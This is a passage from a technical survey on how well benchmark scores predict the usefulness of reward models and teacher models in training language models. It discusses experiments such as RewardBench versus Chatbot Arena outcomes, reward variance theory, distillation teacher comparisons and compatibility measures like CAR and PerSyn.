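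RewardBench (2024) is the most widely used of these benchmarks. Each of its 2,985 prompts comes with a better response and a worse one, and a reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts for which it gives the better response the higher reward. Frick and colleagues object that in benchmarks of this kind the worse response is often artificial. For example, the designers may create it by damaging a good response, which introduces mistakes unlike those models make on their own.

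Frick and colleagues tested whether such scores predict anything about a trained student. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. The student, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all 128,000 responses. For every prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response from a randomly drawn position in the ranking became the rejected one, with the same draw for all nine reward models. The team then used DPO to train one copy of the student for each reward model and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where they collected 12,190 votes in six days.

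The best student reached an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap that means voters would prefer the best student's answer to the worst's about 56% of the time. The original Llama, without this training, scored 1178. Four of the nine students scored slightly below it, but within the margin of error. The largest reward model, Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B, produced the worst student. The reward model InternLM2-7B produced a student that scored 1204, while the student from the 20-billion-parameter version scored 1173.

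Among the nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce students that people liked less. This doesn't show that high scores are bad in general, because the team had deliberately picked high scorers. When all the candidates score well, error accounts for more of the differences in their scores.

Overfitting to the benchmark may also have contributed. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and their new benchmark agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They take this as a sign that those developers may have tuned their models to RewardBench. They describe the dataset used to train the Skywork reward models as preferences curated to produce very high scores on existing benchmarks. Both Skywork models in Frick and colleagues' experiment were among the four whose students fell below the original Llama.

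Frick and colleagues looked for measures that better predict how good a reward model's student will be. The best predictor was the reward model's agreement with individual human votes. How well it ranked the 20 language models had almost no correlation with the student's quality. The same distinction separated GPT-4o's two results. DPO uses the label on each pair, so its results depend on how often those labels are right, and ranking models correctly gives little assurance of that.

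A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories, such as coding or hard prompts, also predicted the students' results better than its average across subjects did, with a correlation as high as 0.80. The team suggests that a student can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. If so, developers should look at a reward model's lowest category scores before its average.

The experiment used only nine reward models, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The strongest correlations pass, but the team compared twelve metrics across twelve subject areas, and some would look strong by chance. The experiment also used only one student model and one training method.

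### How strong is the link between accuracy and results?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied the question in an artificial setting where they could control each reward model's accuracy. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true standard of quality and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement a language model achieved when it was optimized for the copy instead of the true standard.

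They tried two ways of optimizing. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, without any training. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the language model repeatedly writes new responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The copy's accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the best-of-N result and 0.61 with the PPO result.

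Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, though many researchers would call these correlations moderate or fairly strong. Their more important finding is that reward models with nearly the same accuracy produced quite different results, so a lead of a point or two is little reason to choose one over another. Matching the subject of the test prompts to the subject of the task helped in some cases. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, compared with only 0.29 for accuracy on chat prompts. For PPO the advantage disappeared, and the correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics results fell to 0.15.

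They also worked out how accuracy should relate to results under regressional Goodhart, with true quality and random error both normally distributed. They solved their equations numerically, but the relationship has a short form. If a reward model orders a share $a$ of pairs correctly, the fraction of any gain in reward that reflects a real gain in quality is

$$\cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big)$$

At 90% accuracy, about 90% of the gain is real. At 75%, only half of it is, and at 67.7%, the rate at which GPT-4o agrees with Arena voters, 28% would be. At the accuracy that current judges and reward models reach on difficult comparisons, rewards could therefore rise a good deal without a matching improvement in the responses.

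Wen and colleagues' results did not always fit this curve. For some combinations, true quality fell as the language model optimized harder, which random error of this kind cannot explain. This happened even though the team made its inaccurate reward models by flipping labels at random. Real reward models also have systematic biases, such as a preference for length, so the results of optimizing against them could be harder to predict from accuracy alone.

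Most benchmarks compare two responses per prompt. When Wen and colleagues ranked five responses per prompt, the results predicted performance slightly better. For a fixed total number of responses, using more responses per prompt generally helped more than using more prompts.

### The same reward models in two uses

Malik and colleagues repeated the exercise with real reward models, again comparing best-of-N with PPO. For PPO, they trained the same student, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores over nine benchmarks. The student averaged 54.1 before this training, and the official Tülu 3 model trained with DPO averaged 60.3. For best-of-N, the student wrote 16 responses to each benchmark question and the reward model picked one. The two result columns in the table cover different sets of questions, so scores are comparable only within a column.

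| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Student after PPO | Best of 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight from the student's own family | 55.5–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 51.2–53.8 |
| One more from the same family | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| Three trained on flipped preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Two trained only on Skywork's data | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

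The eight reward models in the top row differed by up to 13 points on the benchmark, but after PPO their students differed by at most 1.2 points. The best student came from the lowest-scoring reward model of the eight. Even a reward model that scored 49.8 produced a student that scored 60.2. The benchmark did identify the very bad reward models, which Malik and colleagues had made as controls, but above a modest level, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better student.

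The three reward models with the highest scores gave some of the worst results. They were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the student was a Tülu model from the same model family. PPO with these reward models improved the student by at most 2.3 points, compared with more than 5 for every reward model in the top row. The gap remained when the team tried other training settings. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse, though not as badly. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own student rather than use the finished reward model, which may not suit that student.

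The same three Llama-based reward models performed best in best-of-N. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results was 0.87, though it was lower for IFEval and for PopQA, the test of factual recall. The 113 models' scores vary widely, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain than it would be among the top models alone.

The best-of-N result is more useful than the PPO result for selecting training data, because choosing the best of several finished responses for an SFT dataset is the same step that best-of-N tests. PPO instead uses the reward model to guide a student through thousands of small changes while the student's responses keep shifting. The 0.87 is therefore good evidence that a reward model's benchmark score indicates how well it picks correct responses. But Malik and colleagues graded the selected responses without training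 a student on them. Frick and colleagues did train students on selected responses, and found that the older RewardBench failed to predict which reward model would do best.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A mathematical result helps explain why accuracy matters less in reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, not on how far apart the rewards are. In methods such as PPO, the student writes several responses, and training raises the probability of those with above-average rewards. If all the responses receive nearly the same reward, the student hardly changes.

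They measure the separation with the reward variance. For a prompt $x$, it is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)^2\big]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$, $\bar r$ is the average reward, and the average runs over the responses that the student is likely to write. The same reward model can therefore have a high variance for one student and a low variance for another.

Their main theorem sets a minimum on how long training takes. The time needed to raise the student's average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

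$$V^{-1/3}$$

with $V$ averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward used in training. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient, the quantity that tells training which way to adjust the student, shrinks towards zero as the variance does. That alone would not be enough, because the gradient might grow quickly once training got under way. Razin and colleagues show that it can't, since the terms that govern its growth shrink too.

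Suppose a student is equally likely to give a good answer or a bad one. One reward model scores the good answer 0.8 and the bad one 0.2, while another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both are perfectly accurate because they score the good answer higher. The variances of their scores are 0.09 and 0.000025, a ratio of 3,600, so the student's minimum training time is about 15 times as long with the second reward model.

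Razin and colleagues also prove a more extreme result for a simplified student with a separate adjustable number for every possible response. For any such student, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that teaches arbitrarily slowly and an almost entirely inaccurate one that teaches fast. The inaccurate one gives a very high reward to a single excellent response and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. The student quickly learns to produce the excellent response, so the other mistakes don't matter. Razin and colleagues stress that this doesn't make accurate reward models bad teachers, because at almost any level of accuracy some reward models teach well and others badly.

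They tested the theory by training Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, with rewards of differing accuracy and variance. They treated the rewards from ArmoRM, one of the reward models that Gutierrez and colleagues used to simulate preferences, as correct. They then trained five imperfect reward models and built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's rewards, which kept their order but shrank the differences between them. The sixth was 100% accurate, with a variance of 0.11. The five imperfect models ordered between 59% and 66% of Pythia's own responses correctly and had variances from 0.31 to 0.63.

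The perfectly accurate reward model improved the student's true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself. After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality, and a combination of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, in large part because the team had built the sixth reward model to be both accurate and slow. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because true quality levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and could start to fall.

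In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. No reward model was best for every language model. The rewards from the lowest-scoring one had the highest variance for every language model and rose the most during training, but it was too inaccurate for the responses to improve as much.

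Reward variance doesn't matter when picking the best response from a fixed set. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 lead to the same choice as 0.8 and 0.2, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. A developer who uses a reward model to build an SFT dataset can therefore ignore the variance and focus on accuracy.

However, the accuracy has to hold for the responses that the developer is choosing among, and the same experiment suggests that a benchmark may not measure this. One of the imperfect reward models was trained only on comparisons between the student's own responses, and another only on comparisons in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from other models. On UltraFeedback's responses, the UltraFeedback model was 76% accurate and the model trained on the student's responses was 63% accurate. On the student's responses, the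 UltraFeedback model was 59% accurate and the other was 66% accurate, so a developer who relied on a benchmark of other models' responses would have chosen the less accurate model for the student's.

Wen and colleagues, however, found that testing reward models on responses from the language model they would later be used to optimize predicted the results no more consistently than testing them on RewardBench's mixed collection. But their ten reward models differed only in how many labels the team had flipped, so none had a particular advantage on one source of responses. Publicly available reward models also differ in their training data, so they are closer to Razin and colleagues' case. A developer can check directly by marking a few hundred of the actual candidate responses, by hand or against an answer key, and comparing the reward models on those.

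## Whether higher-scoring models make better teachers

A student model may not learn more from a higher-scoring teacher, even if that teacher writes better responses. Since 2024, several teams have tested this by training copies of the same student on different teachers' responses. In most of these experiments, the highest-scoring teacher did not produce the best student. But some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and in a few experiments the higher-scoring teachers were clearly better.

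### The strongest of three teachers

*Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared three teachers of context learning, or answering questions by applying the facts and rules in a long document. The main test was CL-bench, a benchmark of 1,899 such tasks. A response passes only if a judge model finds that it meets every criterion listed for the task.

For the training data, the team collected 3,515 public documents, such as court opinions and game manuals, and had a language model change the names and numbers in them so that the teachers could not answer from memory of the originals. Three teachers, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, then answered the same questions about the documents. The student, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, learned by SFT to reproduce a teacher's reasoning and answers. It scored 13.7 before training.

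| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student after SFT | Student after SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | – |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 24.5 |

All three teachers helped, but Kimi-K3's lead of 6.1 points over GLM-5.2 had disappeared in their students. One way to describe this is to ask how much of the teacher's advantage the student picked up. If $B$ is the student's score before training, $T$ the teacher's score and $S$ the student's score afterwards, then

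$$S = B + \tau\,(T - B)$$

where $\tau$ is the share of the advantage that carried over. It was 89% for Qwen, 85% for GLM-5.2 and 45% for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 had more to teach, and it would have produced the best student if 69% had carried over. A developer who looks up benchmark scores learns $T$ and can easily measure $B$, but $\tau$ remains unknown until someone trains a student. (The formula is only a way of keeping accounts. A student can overtake its teacher, as Qwen's did after reinforcement learning, and $\tau$ is then above 100%.)

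The 3.1-point gap between Qwen's student and Kimi-K3's is probably real. Its standard error would be about 1.3 points if the tasks were independent, but the true uncertainty is larger because the 1,899 tasks share 500 documents. The comparison may have favored Qwen, because the student model belongs to the same family and the team kept only questions on which the teacher, by default Qwen, met at least 60% of the criteria when given the document. Wu and colleagues suggest that the length of the reasoning explains the gap. Kimi-K3 typically uses about half as many reasoning tokens as Qwen, and its student learned to reason as briefly but did not match its accuracy.

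The team then trained two of the students further with reinforcement learning, using the share of criteria met as the reward. GLM-5.2's student trailed Qwen's by 3.0 points before this stage and by only 0.1 after it. A developer who plans such a stage anyway might therefore lose little by starting with the weaker teacher, at least on tasks like those in the training data. On CL-bench Life, a companion benchmark about everyday situations, the gap grew. Qwen's student led by 12.6 to 10.4 after SFT and by 13.8 to 9.1 after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with Qwen's own lead over GLM-5.2 on that benchmark. The team reports no reinforcement learning result for Kimi-K3's student, so it is unclear whether it would have caught up.

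The choice between Qwen and GLM-5.2 also depends on which skill the developer cares about. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the student's score rose from 57.7 to 71.7 after training on Qwen's answers but fell to 55.7 after training on GLM-5.2's. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the student trained on GLM-5.2's answers scored higher, 90.3 to 86.2.

### Teachers of agents and of reasoning

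An agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as typing commands into a terminal and reading the results. Agents are trained on trajectories, which are records of everything the teacher wrote and did on a task. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared five teachers that all did well on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories from each teacher. They then tested these students on Terminal-Bench, on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and on OT-TBLite, a set of 100 terminal tasks that includes easier ones.

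| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified | OT-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Plain average | Normalized average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 18.2 | +0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 18.6 | +0.66 |
| GLM 5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 18.3 | +0.66 |
| GLM 4.6 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 | 16.5 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 11.9 | −1.47 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five on these benchmarks but was the worst teacher. Its student came last on all three tests and averaged 4.5 points less than the next worst. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the reported standard errors, is about 1.2 points, so chance in the test runs is unlikely to explain it. GPT-5.3-Codex was still far better than no teacher, since Qwen3-8B averaged only 2.7 before training.

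The order of the best teachers is much less certain. Raoof and colleagues call GLM 4.7 the best and stress that it is older than Kimi K2.5 and does worse on benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench. But the plain averages of the top three students are within half a point of each other, and the standard error of the difference between any two is more than a point. Their order also depends on the method of averaging. The normalized average measures how many standard deviations each student is above or below the mean on each benchmark, so the three benchmarks count equally. The plain average gives more weight to SWE-bench Verified, where the students differ most, and puts Kimi K2.5 first and GLM 4.7 third.

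The choice of tasks may also have favored GLM 4.7. The team had earlier used it as the teacher when comparing 95 sources of tasks, and built the teacher comparison from the sources that had worked best. Other teachers might have done better with other tasks. The experiment therefore provides one clear case of a strong model that taught badly, but little information about how to rank the other four.

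An earlier study from the same open-source project found a smaller reversal. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, generated 31,600 examples for each option they tested, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. Training on examples from Alibaba's QwQ-32B produced higher scores than training on examples from DeepSeek-R1, by 1.9 points in programming and 2.6 in mathematics, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scores higher on the target benchmarks.

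The same study's comparisons of question sources typically had standard errors of about half a point for programming averages and one point for mathematics. If the teacher comparison was about as precise, the programming result is fairly secure and the mathematics result is borderline. There is some reason to trust the direction of the results, because the team had used DeepSeek-R1 as the default teacher while choosing the questions, and any advantage from that would have gone to DeepSeek-R1. However, QwQ-32B and the student both belong to the Qwen family, as did the best teacher and the student in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

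Guha and colleagues then used QwQ-32B as the teacher for a dataset of 1.2 million examples. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3 over twelve benchmarks. A model of similar size that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses averaged 42.9. The difference can't be credited to the teacher alone, because the two datasets also differ in their questions and size.

### Larger models from the same family

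Models from different companies differ in style, length and much else besides strength. Models from one family have more in common, and the larger ones usually score higher, so comparing sizes within a family is a fairer test of strength. Xu and colleagues could do this because nineteen of their twenty teachers came from six open families. Each of the nineteen responded to the same 100,000 prompts, and the team trained five students with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on the responses. They scored each student by its average win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard (a set of 500 challenging requests), which both use GPT models as judges.

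In five families, a mid-sized model was a better teacher than a larger one. Gemma 2 9B outperformed Gemma 2 27B with almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B outperformed the 405B version. Qwen2 7B also outperformed Qwen2 72B, Qwen2.5 7B outperformed Qwen2.5 32B, and Microsoft's Phi-3 Small outperformed Phi-3 Medium. Smaller models were not always better teachers, though, since Qwen2.5 7B did not outperform Qwen2.5 72B, which was one of the two best teachers of all.

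The difference between two teachers can be small. In a separate comparison, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B scored 14.9 when taught by Gemma 2 9B and 13.2 when taught by Gemma 2 27B. The standard error of that difference, estimated roughly from the number of test questions, is about 1.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. That the pattern recurs across several students and model families is better evidence than any one pair.

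Geng and colleagues reached a different result with one of the same model families. When they trained students by SFT on responses from Qwen 2.5 models, stronger teachers produced steadily larger gains. They scored students on benchmarks that mostly have right answers, while Xu and colleagues used only LLM judges, which could explain part of the disagreement. A larger teacher might make a student more accurate without making its answers score higher with a judge that rewards style. Nobody has tested this by scoring the same students both ways.

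### The case of GPT-4

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 was a worse teacher than all six open models in one comparison. The student model, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, scored 5.7 with GPT-4 as its teacher, 16.2 with Qwen2.5 72B, and 12.1 with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. This comparison used a different set of 100,000 prompts, collected from several public datasets.

The team suspects that GPT-4's short answers lowered its score as a teacher, because the students learned to answer briefly and the judges favored longer answers. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Half of each student's score is an AlpacaEval win rate statistically corrected for length, and on that half GPT-4's student scored 6.6 against 19.2 for Qwen's. The correction may be incomplete, but it would have to miss a very large effect to explain that gap.

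It is also unclear whether GPT-4 was the stronger model. OpenAI released the first version in March 2023, and models improved rapidly before Qwen2.5 72B came out in September 2024. The comparison is therefore good evidence against choosing a teacher for its reputation, as many developers of open datasets were doing with GPT-4 at the time, but weaker evidence against choosing one for its current benchmark scores.

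Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment with a single teacher, which avoids the problem of comparing different models. Gemma 2 9B wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model, ArmoRM, picked the best and the worst. The team then trained one student on the best responses and another on the worst. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B scored 13.9 when trained on the best responses and 12.0 when trained on the worst. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the scores were 17.4 and 15.1.

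So students did learn more from the same teacher's better responses, at least by the standards of a reward model and LLM judges, which may share some biases. But the best of five responses raised the two students' scores by only 0.2 and 0.7 points over a single random response from the same teacher. Changing the teacher often made a much larger difference. In the GPT-4 comparison, for example, the student scored 8.9 with Llama 3.1 70B as the teacher, 6.0 points less than with Gemma 2 9B.

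### Do scores predict teaching across many models?

A few reversals show that the strongest model can be a poor teacher, but not how often this happens. In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) looked at whether higher-scoring models are better teachers on average. They compared ten teachers in six languages, including Arabic and Japanese, and trained 240 students in all. In the main experiment, each teacher produced 10,500 examples per language, and the student was the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 7B.

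They measured each student's progress on a benchmark as

$$\frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{ref}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{base}}$ is the student's score before training and $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a version of the student the Allen Institute had already trained to follow instructions. A value of 1 means the new data worked as well as the Allen Institute's own. The formula resembles the one for the transferred share $\tau$, with this reference model in place of the teacher.

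The team averaged this measure over three benchmarks, one each for cultural knowledge, mathematics and chat. They then combined the average with four measures of the data itself: the diversity of the prompts, the diversity of the responses, how predictable the responses were to the untrained student, and an LLM judge's ratings. Google's Gemma 3 27B had the highest combined score, 0.73, and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, −0.36. Llama 3.1 70B ranked ninth of the ten, below the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

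Neither a teacher's size nor its average on multilingual benchmarks was a statistically significant predictor of the combined score ($p = 0.51$ and $p = 0.53$). This does not show that size and benchmark scores are irrelevant, because in a simple comparison of ten teachers only a correlation above about 0.63 would be significant. Repeating the experiment across languages and random seeds only measured the same ten teachers more precisely.

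The estimates are very uncertain. For each unit of the logarithm of parameter count, the combined score rose by 0.053, with a standard error of 0.080. If the logarithm is natural, moving from a teacher with 4 billion parameters to one with 70 billion would raise the score by about 0.15, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.6. The best and worst teachers differed by only 1.1, so the data are compatible with either no effect of size or a considerable one. The estimate for benchmark averages was also positive, but its standard error was more than one and a half times as large.

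The combined score is also an imperfect test of the premise. A teacher can do well on it by producing varied prompts even if its student learns little. In two-thirds of the examples, the teacher wrote the responses and also wrote or translated the prompts, so the experiment measures more than response quality. A regression on the students' results alone would test the premise more directly.

The results within individual families differ from the overall regression. With the OLMo student, Gemma 3 scored 0.47 at 4 billion parameters, 0.60 at 12 billion and 0.73 at 27 billion, and Llama 3.1 rose from −0.36 at 8 billion to 0.14 at 70 billion. Size seems to have helped within both families, as Geng and colleagues found for Qwen 2.5. But even the smallest Gemma model was a better teacher than the largest Llama, and when families differ this much, a regression across all ten teachers can easily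 miss a trend within them.

The trend was less regular with other students. Miranda and colleagues repeated the comparison in three languages with four students. Llama 3.1 70B was a better teacher than the 8B version every time, but the order of the Gemma models changed. For a Llama 3.1 8B student, Gemma 3 4B was the best of twelve teachers, ahead of both larger versions.

### When a stronger teacher helps

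In most of the reversals, even the weaker teacher was probably well ahead of the student. A stronger teacher has a more obvious advantage when the weaker one can hardly do the task. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes such a case. Verus, a tool that checks whether a Rust program meets its specification, often needs a written proof to do so. Few such proofs exist, so the team generated 6.9 million verified programs and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on them. They then added trajectories of an agent working out proofs, and compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini as the model behind the agent.

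The test had 560 proof tasks from real software systems, and a model passed a task if any of 100 attempts produced a valid proof. Before learning from trajectories, the student passed 15% of the tasks. It passed 39% after learning from Claude's trajectories and 15% after learning from o4-mini's. When the students had further attempts to correct their failed proofs, they passed 49% with Claude's trajectories, 22% with o4-mini's and 20% without any.

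The teachers' own results fit this pattern. Claude passed 46% of the tasks and o4-mini passed 15%, so o4-mini had no advantage over the student to pass on. In the earlier formula, $T - B$ was 31 points for Claude and zero for o4-mini. The student gained about 77% of Claude's 31-point advantage.

Part of Claude's advantage may come from supplying more trajectories. The procedure keeps a trajectory only if it ends in a valid proof. Claude succeeded on 871 of 2,000 synthetic programs in a single try, and a weaker model would presumably have succeeded on fewer. The paper doesn't report how many trajectories o4-mini supplied, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. For a developer with a fixed set of problems, though, getting more valid examples is a good reason to prefer a strong teacher, because filtering out a weak teacher's failed proofs leaves those problems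 without examples.

The amount of reasoning in the trajectories may matter too. The team tried several models and found the Claude Sonnet logs particularly informative, with detailed reasoning before each action. If OpenAI's models record less of their reasoning, that could have made o4-mini a less effective teacher here, and GPT-5.3-Codex a less effective one in Raoof and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.3-Codex could do the tasks very well, so lack of ability can't explain its poor result as a teacher.

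Scores are therefore most useful for ruling teachers out. A model that does no better than the student on a task can teach it little about that task, and a developer can check this before generating any data. When all the candidates score well above the student, a lead of a few points is weak evidence about which will teach best, and GPT-5.3-Codex shows that even the strongest candidate can be the wrong choice. Within one family, the larger model is a reasonable first guess, but the reversals Xu and colleagues found make it worth testing a mid-sized one, which also costs less to run.

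A developer needs to compare the teacher and student on every skill the student should keep. On VerusBench, a set of 150 small programs, the student originally passed 57% on the first attempt, while Claude passed only 46%. Training on Claude's trajectories made the student much better at proofs for large systems but reduced its first-attempt pass rate on VerusBench to 18%. With 100 attempts per program, its pass rate fell only from 79% to 75%.

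## What else might predict a good teacher

Benchmark scores often fail to identify the best teacher, so researchers have looked for better predictors. Most of their proposals involve compatibility, meaning how well a teacher's responses fit what the student can already produce. Xu and colleagues compare a poorly matched teacher to an excellent college textbook that primary school pupils would struggle to learn from.

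If compatibility matters, different students should have different best teachers. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired eleven teachers of mathematical reasoning with five students and found that results varied a good deal from pair to pair. Xu and colleagues report that the pretrained version of Gemma 2 2B scored 12.9 after learning from the finished version of the same model, compared with 10.9 from Gemma 2 9B and 11.5 from Gemma 2 27B. No developer would need that teacher, since the finished model already exists, but the result suggests that a close fit can matter more than a large difference in strength.

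### The Compatibility-Adjusted Reward

Xu and colleagues propose a formula for ranking teachers without training a student on each one. They call it the Compatibility-Adjusted Reward (CAR):

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here $r$ is the average reward that a reward model gives the teacher's responses, and $L$ is the student's average loss on those responses before training. Xu and colleagues use the loss to measure compatibility because it is low when the student already assigns the responses high probability. The formula includes the reward because loss alone would favor a teacher that gave simple, poor answers to everything. The constant $\beta$, which they set to 3, controls how much the loss counts.

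Suppose one teacher's responses have an average reward of 2.0 and a loss of 0.6, while another's have a reward of 1.8 and a loss of 0.4. The first teacher's CAR is 2.0/2.8, or 0.71, and the second's is 1.8/2.2, or 0.82. The second teacher ranks higher, even though its responses are slightly worse, because they are more familiar to the student.

Xu and colleagues compared the CAR rankings of 19 teachers with the actual results of five students. The rank correlation averaged 0.889, compared with 0.871 for the average reward alone from the best of the three reward models they tried. That gain of 0.018 is about the same as correcting one swap between two teachers three places apart. About 70% of it came from one student, Qwen2.5-3B, and for Llama 3.2 3B, CAR did very slightly worse than the reward alone.

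The choice of reward model made a bigger difference than adding the loss. With a smaller reward model, the average correlation was 0.804 for the reward alone and 0.798 for CAR. CAR did better for only three of the five students, although Xu and colleagues say that it still does better in this case. With ArmoRM, the correlation for the reward alone was only 0.566. A developer would therefore gain more from finding a good reward model than from adding the loss.

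The paper also doesn't explain why $\beta$ is 3, and it doesn't test that value on students that weren't used to choose it. If the team tried several values and kept the best, some of the small gain may come from that choice.

More basically, the formula works as intended only when rewards are positive. With a reward of −1.0, a loss of 0.4 gives a CAR of −0.45 and a loss of 0.6 gives −0.36, so the less compatible teacher ranks higher. Even with positive rewards, the ranking depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Reward models that use the Bradley–Terry formula learn only the differences between rewards, so their zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 1.5 from both rewards in the earlier example would leave every preference between responses unchanged, but it would change the CAR values to 0.18 and 0.14, reversing the order of the teachers.

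### Equal loss, opposite effects

The loss may also be a poor measure of compatibility. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small students on about 5 million tokens of text that pretrained models had written without any prompt. Their main student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, improved most when it trained on its own text. Text from Qwen2.5-7B came second, and text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model trained with a different recipe, came third. Text from Llama 3.2 1B helped least and often made the student worse.

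When Qwen was the student, its average loss per token was 9.10 on its own text and 9.01 on Llama's. By that measure the two texts were almost equally compatible with it, but only its own text improved its reasoning. When Llama was the student, its losses on its own text and on Qwen's were also nearly equal, at 8.88 and 8.93, but Qwen's text was less useful to it, so Qwen's text was not better for every student.

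Alemohammad and colleagues also tested whether text closer in meaning to a benchmark's questions helped more. They divided the Qwen student's own text by its similarity to GSM8K questions and trained on each part separately. Both parts raised the GSM8K score by about the same amount. All the text came from one source, so similarity might still help to distinguish between sources.

They conclude that the usefulness of synthetic data depends on the source and the student together. They hypothesize that two texts can be equally hard for a student to predict and still push its parameters in different directions, only one of which builds on what it has already learned. They did not measure those directions.

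The experiment was also very different from ordinary teaching. A loss of 9.1 means the student gave a typical token a probability of about 1 in 9,000, whereas a teacher's fluent answer to a prompt would be far more predictable. The students in these comparisons had at most a billion parameters. The results show that average loss can fail as a predictor, but not how often it fails on normal responses.

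*In Good GRACEs* (2025) proposes a measure, GRACE, that does account for gradient directions. It computes the student's gradients on each teacher's responses and combines their size, which indicates how well teacher and student match, with their variety, which indicates how diverse the data are. GRACE correlated more strongly with the student's accuracy than the teacher's own performance or the student's loss did. Choosing a teacher by GRACE instead of using the best-performing one improved the student's results by 7% on GSM8K and 2% on MATH.

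### A different teacher for each prompt

CAR and GRACE each choose one teacher for a whole dataset, even though a different teacher may be best for each prompt. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, introduce a method called PerSyn that assigns every prompt its own teacher. It scores a response $y$ as

$$(1-\alpha)\,q(y) + \alpha\,\ell(y)$$

where $q$ is the response's quality and $\ell$ is its learnability, defined as the average log-probability that the student gives its tokens. For general instructions a reward model supplies the quality, and for mathematics it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Learnability is the student's loss with the sign reversed, so this formula uses the same two ingredients as CAR. But PerSyn normalizes both across the teachers and adds them, so the zero point of the reward scale doesn't matter.

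Scoring responses this way would normally require every teacher to answer every prompt. PerSyn avoids this by training a small model, the router, to predict the best teacher from the prompt alone. All the teachers answer 2,500 prompts, and the router is trained on the scores of those responses. It then picks one teacher to answer each remaining prompt. With 19 teachers and 50,000 prompts, this takes about 95,000 responses instead of 950,000. Students trained on the router's choices scored within 0.7 points of students trained on choices made after every teacher had answered every prompt.

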